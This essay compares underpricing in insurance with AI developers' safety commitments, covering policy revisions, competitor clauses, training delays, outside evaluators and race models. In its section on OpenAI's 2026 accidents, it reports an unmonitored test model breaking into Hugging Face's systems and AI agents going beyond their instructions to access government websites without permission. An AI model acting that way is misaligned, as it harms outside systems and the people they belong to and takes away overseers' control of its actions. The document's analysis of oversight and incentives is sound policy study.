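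The same doubts apply to reinsurers. In August 2026, AM Best asked whether they could stay disciplined with capital at record levels, and said the next 12 months might settle the question. Howard (2026), in *Can Reinsurers Maintain Underwriting Discipline or Will ‘Irrational’ Competition Return?*, recounts the agency's reasons for caution. After the hurricanes of 2005, a group of new reinsurers set up in Bermuda, and people in the market wondered whether better catastrophe models and risk management would make the cycle milder. Many reinsurers later lost their discipline under competition.

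## How have AI developers' safety commitments changed as competition has grown?

Some AI developers have weakened their written promises because of competition, but they have still delayed or held back models over safety or security concerns. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, yet in November it delayed training its next model to improve its safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival behaved recklessly, but in September 2026 it held back a new model because its own researchers had security concerns.

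### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

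The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also press the US government to act.

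The table shows the main revisions, most of which Anthropic lists in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three; wider exception for reckless rivals | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No duty to design the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
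| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No promise to pause; tougher security becomes a recommendation | Regular risk reports; public safety goals; promises to match careful rivals |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | | Anthropic may pause in other cases too; its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons requires a more capable model | The same threshold covers less deadly weapons |
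| July 2026 | 3.4 | Fewer employees must receive unredacted risk reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Most of the smaller changes have a plausible technical reason. For example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments because testing every three months had lowered the quality of the tests.

The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because it made Anthropic's security standard narrower and easier to meet just when Anthropic had to meet it. In the same month, Anthropic first applied the safeguards known as ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards.

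### Why Anthropic removed the promise

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

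Second, the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they hadn't. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which said that the strictest level of security was "currently not possible".

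Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. One of the company's executives told Time, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

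Competition best explains why Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. A company has a good reason to stop promising a safeguard that is impossible, but it can still stop training. Pausing is unattractive because rivals could pull ahead in the meantime. Politics matters because a law that made every developer pause would have removed much of that disadvantage. Uncertain tests might justify redrawing the thresholds, but they don't explain why Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when a model crosses one.

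Anthropic was responding to competition that it expected, though. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". No rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, and it changed its promise before the promise had required a pause.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had made the promise look more binding than it was. Many readers thought the company would pause regardless of what its rivals did, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

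The promise was always conditional, but this is only a partial defence because Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. The exception applied only if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had always reserved the right to rewrite the policy, so anyone relying on the promise was relying on Anthropic not to change its mind.

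Another reply is that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. Williams and Freund agree, and the company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections or something at least as strong. But the promise to pause was mainly about future models, so keeping today's safeguards doesn't answer the complaint. Anthropic had also planned to protect more advanced models against theft by governments, and now it only recommends this to the industry as a whole. It no longer promises to make a full safety case once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

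Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also noted that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. An insurer has a similar reason to understate its reserves when an honest figure would force it to raise prices. Still, they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so would now cause less of a scandal.

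### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some it uses only internally. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

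Anthropic has kept to these new procedures so far. It published its first risk report with version 3.0, and its *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. The company records in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to show that its automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged its success itself, and it had chosen targets it thought were achievable.

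The risk reports also allow a competitive argument, known as a marginal risk argument. Even if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, it can go ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to someone planning an attack, and the chance of an attack is 5% a year. If one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, and the risk might fall only to 4.9%. Each company could truthfully report that it added 0.1 percentage points, although the risk would almost disappear if all five withdrew.

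Anthropic has put some limits on its use of this argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

### When rivals would make Anthropic stricter

Version 3.0 of the policy also added a competitor clause, in an appendix. The clause mainly applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first two rows of the table show Anthropic's own cases, and the other rows follow from what the clause leaves out.

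| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| At least one competitor is close and can't make that case | No delay |
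| It can't tell which situation applies | To use its best judgment |

The third situation is probably the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely to last. A single competitor without good safeguards is enough to rule out the second situation. An insurer with the same rule would insist on an adequate price only if it had no serious rivals or if they all charged enough too.

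Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime. In April 2026, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic called this addition a clarification, and it doesn't require the company to pause.

Under the July 2026 version, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation could plausibly explain much of it. For example, if better chips and methods normally multiplied effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth in one. A steady pace wouldn't count,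 even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

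This partly supports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. Once crossing the threshold would no longer trigger an automatic pause, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had crossed it. But the announcement was in a document for people buying its shares, and companies have legal reasons not to hide important facts from investors.

### Competitor clauses at other developers

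OpenAI added its competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

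Google DeepMind set no such minimum in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. That would let the company weaken its commitments as far as its rivals weaken theirs, though it might choose to keep them stronger.

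Meta's framework of February 2025 contained a less obvious version of the same idea. Meta said it would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and it couldn't reduce the risk. A model no longer meets that condition once a rival's product offers attackers the same help, so a careless release by another developer could weaken Meta's commitment without Meta changing its policy or announcing anything.

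OpenAI's clause lets it relax a strict default, while Anthropic's requires it to exceed a minimum under certain conditions. Suppose a company would test a model for eight weeks if it had no competitors, and its closest rival tests for three. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the company starts at eight weeks and can go down to just over three if it publicly admits doing so. Under one like Anthropic's, it starts at its own minimum, perhaps four weeks, and goes up only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful. Although Anthropic's clause can only raise its duties, the company stays at its minimum by default, whereas OpenAI has to make a public admission to become less strict.

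OpenAI may soon change its clause. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because the framework no longer fit the models the company was building.

### Testing time and missing reports in 2025

The best evidence that competition affected practice comes from early 2025. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test some of OpenAI's latest models, when they had previously had several months. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

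Criddle's sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both could be true, because automated tests can check known dangers faster but are less likely to find the kind of problem that took human testers two months to notice.

Companies also published safety reports less reliably that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model wasn't one of its most advanced. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation in August. Customers were using these models before anyone outside the companies could check what safety tests had been run, though a late report doesn't prove that a company skipped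 its tests.

Independent scores don't show a general decline over the same period. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. The institute changed some of its criteria between editions, and grades based largely on published documents may improve through better paperwork alone. Even so, the scores are evidence against the idea that every part of safety was getting worse.

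### OpenAI's accidents and delays in 2026

OpenAI became stricter in the summer of 2026, after an unreleased model it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

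OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the break-in and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross the highest danger threshold for hacking. The company paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold.

OpenAI also began to require constant monitoring when it trained its most capable models, and this increased the computing power needed by about 20%. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less training. Few safety measures have a burden that is so easy to measure, and OpenAI accepted it while competing with companies that might not.

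The delay to Astra was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and had released the model by 11 September.

Later that month OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models, after its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and some had accessed government websites without permission. It then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

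New knowledge explains these delays better than competition does. OpenAI had learned that its models could do things it hadn't expected, much as cyber insurers learned from ransomware that their customers' security was too weak. Politics may also have contributed to the delays, since OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to slow down. Astra was so popular that the company ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause in training costs less when paying customers can use the same chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals, which suggests that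 he still saw competition as an obstacle to going further.

It is less clear whether OpenAI strengthened the staff responsible for this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

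On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to make the models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, or how reliably they follow human intentions and values. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

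Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at improving the next one. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If a rival were three months behind, a delay that long would halve Anthropic's lead.

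Nine months after removing its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily postponed a training run, which is strong evidence against the idea that competition always makes developers less careful. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also did not present it as a duty under the competitor clause.

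But Anthropic paused the release while under heavy criticism from people who worry about AI safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition had declared that it wasn't a safe AI company. Anthropic had also just concluded that AI was about to speed up its own research dramatically. Both this conclusion and the public pressure fit the timing of the pause, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

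Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster, but the rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend.

The delay is also shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current on 2 December, and for now it can end the delay at will.

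### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers have mostly judged their own safety. Even Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Evaluators with this access can examine how the company actually works as well as the results it chooses to report, which would make it harder for the company to shorten a test or switch off monitoring unnoticed.

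OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first outside assessors. They work on site within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope is an important limit because an assessor who examines only monitoring systems, for instance, may never learn that the company has cut back on something else.

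Competition may have encouraged this change. Amodei has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the others. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI had its own two months later.

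The order of events fits that account but doesn't prove it. The White House had called for similar industry-wide steps in an agreement on superintelligence, and OpenAI had its own reasons to seek outside help after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei is also describing the effect of his own strategy. But competition for researchers could plausibly raise standards, because a researcher choosing between two employers can see a public commitment to outside scrutiny more easily than a customer can judge the quality of a safety test.

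## Do the causes of underpricing operate among AI developers?

Most causes of underpricing in insurance have a counterpart among AI developers. A developer's owners wouldn't bear all the losses from a catastrophe, its customers can't judge most of its precautions, and it may lose business if it delays. The two industries also differ in two large ways. Getting ahead may be worth far more in AI than in insurance, and AI developers don't receive a steady flow of claims that would expose their mistakes.

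For a developer, the nearest equivalent of underpricing is skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

### Harm greater than the company's value

Limited liability weakens owners' incentives only if the harm could exceed what their company can pay. Anthropic could pay for most accidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. The $131 billion is more than natural catastrophes cost insurers worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

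A catastrophe could cost much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) summarises the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. It also said that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) singled out this warning from the more usual ones.

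Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage. A precaution that reduces the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But the owners can't lose more than their company, so the precaution saves them only $1 billion in expected losses. They would pay $800 million for it but not $3 billion, although it would be worth $3 billion to everyone else.

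The example assumes that courts would make the developer pay everything it could. If nobody could prove which company's model an attacker had used, the owners would have even less reason to buy the precaution. Injured people might also have to share the company's assets with its suppliers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the cash it holds.

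A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the distortions that could make frontier developers take too little care, and finds the distortions most serious for catastrophic risks. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the judgment-proof problem arises whenever the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay.

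### More to lose, and more to win

Leading AI developers have a high franchise value, which should encourage their owners to be careful. In May 2026 investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed ways a failure could reduce that value, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers.

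Anthropic doesn't resemble an insurer that underprices to survive. In the first half of 2026 its cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, although it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's shares had become more valuable, which increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares. A developer that had fallen behind and was running out of money would be more like HIH, the Australian insurer that kept its prices low because it needed cash.

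Franchise value encourages caution less reliably in AI than in insurance, because a developer might also lose much of it by moving too slowly. An insurer that turns down underpriced business usually just shrinks for a while. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI.

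Suppose two developers each have a 40% chance of leading the industry. Skipping a precaution would raise a developer's chance by two percentage points, but it would also add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that wipes out the owners' investment.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it leads | $3.0 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Value if it falls behind | $0.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
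| Average value | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Gain from a better chance of leading | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of the extra accident risk | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Owners' best choice | Skip the precaution | Keep the precaution |

The owners of both companies have $1.5 trillion at stake, but A's owners do better by taking the risk because so much of A's value depends on coming first. Most insurers are more like B, whose value depends less on coming first.

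So far, AI developers' revenue also looks more like B's situation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the slower company has still done extremely well. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it made the leader's advantage permanent, or even if owners only believed that it might.

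### Customers who can't see the danger, or don't bear it

Like insurance customers, a developer's customers can't easily judge the company's risks, and other people may bear the loss.

Even specialists struggle to judge a developer's risks from published evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A business choosing between two models has much less evidence than the evaluators had.

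Customers can still punish failures that affect them directly. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company will probably look for another supplier. Trout argues that market pressure does much more to prevent these product accidents than to prevent accidents that hurt people outside the sale. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because the customer would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. We therefore expect competition to favour reliability over protection against catastrophe.

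A developer can also advertise its caution to help sell its products, whereas a cautious insurer has to charge more, which customers dislike. This difference favours caution among AI developers. The State of AI describes Anthropic's warnings about existential risk as having distinguished its products for years, and Morningstar's analyst calls safety central to the company's brand.

But customers are buying a reputation and can't check all the work behind it, so the developer has a stronger commercial reason to keep the precautions they notice than the ones they don't. The State of AI also reports the view of Coxon, a departing employee who had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Coxon called the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's account, and it doesn't identify any precaution that Anthropic dropped.

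A developer's reputation also depends partly on its rivals. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. If customers and regulators blamed all developers for one company's accident, the careless company would bear only part of the reputational damage, and careful companies would benefit less from their care.

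### The cost of waiting while a rival releases

An established insurer might match a rival's price to keep its renewals, but an AI developer is more likely to match a rival's release date, because customers notice a new model but not how long it was tested. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could affect its competitive position and customer relationships. Companies routinely list such risks in filings for investors, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognised the pressure but doesn't show that it gave in to it.

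Fast growth makes a delay more expensive. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year grows by about 30% in six weeks. If a delay stopped its growth for six weeks and growth then resumed at the old rate, its revenue would stay about 23% lower than without the delay. An insurer growing by 10% a year would lose only about 1%. A developer would probably lose well under 23%, because it can keep winning customers for its existing models during the delay. Anthropic's growth had also slowed by the third quarter of 2026.

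A developer that shortens a test to match a hasty rival knows less about the risk it is taking, whereas an insurer can match a rival's low price and still know what its claims are likely to cost.

Developers don't always give in to the pressure to keep up. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that the company wouldn't slow down by itself.

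### Plenty of money, most of it promised

Abundant capital pushes insurance prices down, and leading AI developers have also found it easy to raise money. Fortune reports that demand for Anthropic's May share sale was so intense that it led to worries about "financial shenanigans" in private markets.

Investors' enthusiasm has let Anthropic make computing commitments that leave less room for a long delay. The commitments total $800 billion, about 25 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, so the company can meet them only if it grows enormously or raises much more money. More money should still make precautions easier to afford, since a developer with $131 billion doesn't need to skip a test to save on staff.

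Developers compete for this capital as well as for customers. Fortune reported that before Anthropic went public, some people speculated that investors would be less interested in buying shares in its less profitable rival if Anthropic listed first.

None of this proves that abundant capital has loosened safety standards. Money was plentiful throughout the same year, when Anthropic both removed its promise to pause and delayed a training run. Capital may matter mainly because it pays for more competitors and larger training runs, which strengthen the other pressures.

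### The most optimistic developer moves first

Something like the winner's curse can happen when several developers decide separately whether a new kind of model is safe enough to release.

Suppose the true chance of a serious accident is 2%, and every developer would release the model if it thought the chance was below 1.5%. Their estimates are normally distributed around 2%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A single developer would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. With five developers making independent estimates, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout discusses it alongside the winner's curse as a problem for the industry.

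In practice, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research differ a great deal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The team also said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Estimates of how likely the speed-up is to cause a disaster probably differ even more, because there are no past disasters to check them against.

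A developer can add a margin to its estimates, as experienced insurers do, but experience won't tell it how large the margin should be.

### A race in which nobody makes a mistake

Developers might take too many risks even if they all knew exactly how dangerous their models were. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

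- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

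When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

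s = µ / (en), or s = 1 if that figure is above 1

With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If every team's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to deter the runner-up, so it chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

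The next table gives averages over all the capabilities the teams might have, with µ = 2 and e = 1. For comparison, the last two columns show how far the lowest price falls below the claims cost on average for the earlier insurers, which estimate a cost of 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

| Competitors | Disaster risk: no capabilities known | Disaster risk: own capability known | Disaster risk: all capabilities known | Insurance shortfall: no correction | Insurance shortfall: full correction |
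|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 5.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 8.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% | 11.6 | 0 |

Extra rivals are dangerous for different reasons in the two models. In the insurance example, more competitors cause underpricing only if insurers fail to allow for them, and insurers can learn from experience to allow for this. In the race, more teams make disaster more likely even though every team chooses correctly for itself. Experience wouldn't help, because a team that understood the race perfectly would still cut its safety level.

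Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Better information also seems to have opposite effects in the two models. If insurers halved the errors in their estimates, the average shortfall with five competitors and no correction would fall from 11.6 to 5.8. In the race with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. Public knowledge can therefore be safer than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues note, but neither is ever safer than having no information.

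Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of information. Insurers are learning what a policy will cost, while the teams are learning who is ahead. In the race model, the teams already know how dangerous their own AI is. Better evidence about danger could therefore make developers more careful, even if news about a rival's progress made them less so.

Evidence about the danger of AI often also reveals a developer's competitive position. Data on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for example, would help outsiders judge the danger, but would also show rivals how far ahead the company is and perhaps how to catch up. Anthropic said it made its redactions to avoid accelerating other developers. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

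The race model leaves out customers, courts and reputation, and allows only one winner. It probably exaggerates the pressure on today's developers, who can come second and still earn billions. Its assumptions would fit better if developers came to believe that the first to achieve recursive self-improvement would win everything.

### The missing correction

An insurer that underprices its policies eventually learns this from its claims. Suppose it sells 10,000 policies and expects 1% of customers to make a claim, but the true figure is 3%. It will get about 300 claims instead of about 100, a difference too large to put down to chance.

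Suppose a developer skips a precaution, and this raises the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3% a year. The chance of getting through five years without an accident falls from 95% to 86%. No accident is still the most likely result, and after five years without one, the managers may decide that the precaution would have been a waste of money. If an accident does happen, investigators may not be able to trace it to the missing precaution.

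Heavy losses also limit underpricing in insurance, because they drain the capital that insurers need to sell more cover. An AI accident that mainly hurt people outside the company would leave the developer's chips and staff in place. It would reduce the developer's ability to build the next model only if courts, customers, investors or governments reacted strongly enough.

Smaller accidents can provide some of the missing correction. OpenAI began constantly monitoring its most capable models in training after one of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company responded quickly, without the threat of bankruptcy. But that response depended on an accident that was serious enough to notice without being ruinous, and on managers treating it as a warning.

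Developers may also have less time to learn from their mistakes. Brinsa points out that a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one before outsiders know that the first exists. If the interval between models shrinks, a developer could build several more while relying on a mistaken judgement about the first.

### A growth test for AI developers

Researchers found signs of underpricing by checking whether fast-growing insurers later had to raise their estimates of claims. They could look for a similar pattern among AI developers:

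revision = b₀ + b₁ × growth + other influences

Here the revision is the difference between a developer's published estimate of a risk and a better estimate made, say, a year later. Growth could be the developer's increase in revenue or use compared with other developers. If developers win business by taking too little care and then understating the risk, b₁ should be positive.

Both estimates must describe the same models on the same date. A higher figure for a newer model may only mean that it is more dangerous, just as higher claims on this year's policies don't prove that last year's reserve was too low. Mowshowitz collected estimates of Anthropic's speed-up that rose from at least 1.5 times to about 1.7 and then 1.9. The last increase came from adding recent internal models to the data, so it doesn't show that the earlier estimates were wrong when Anthropic made them.

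The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was more definite than the private one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

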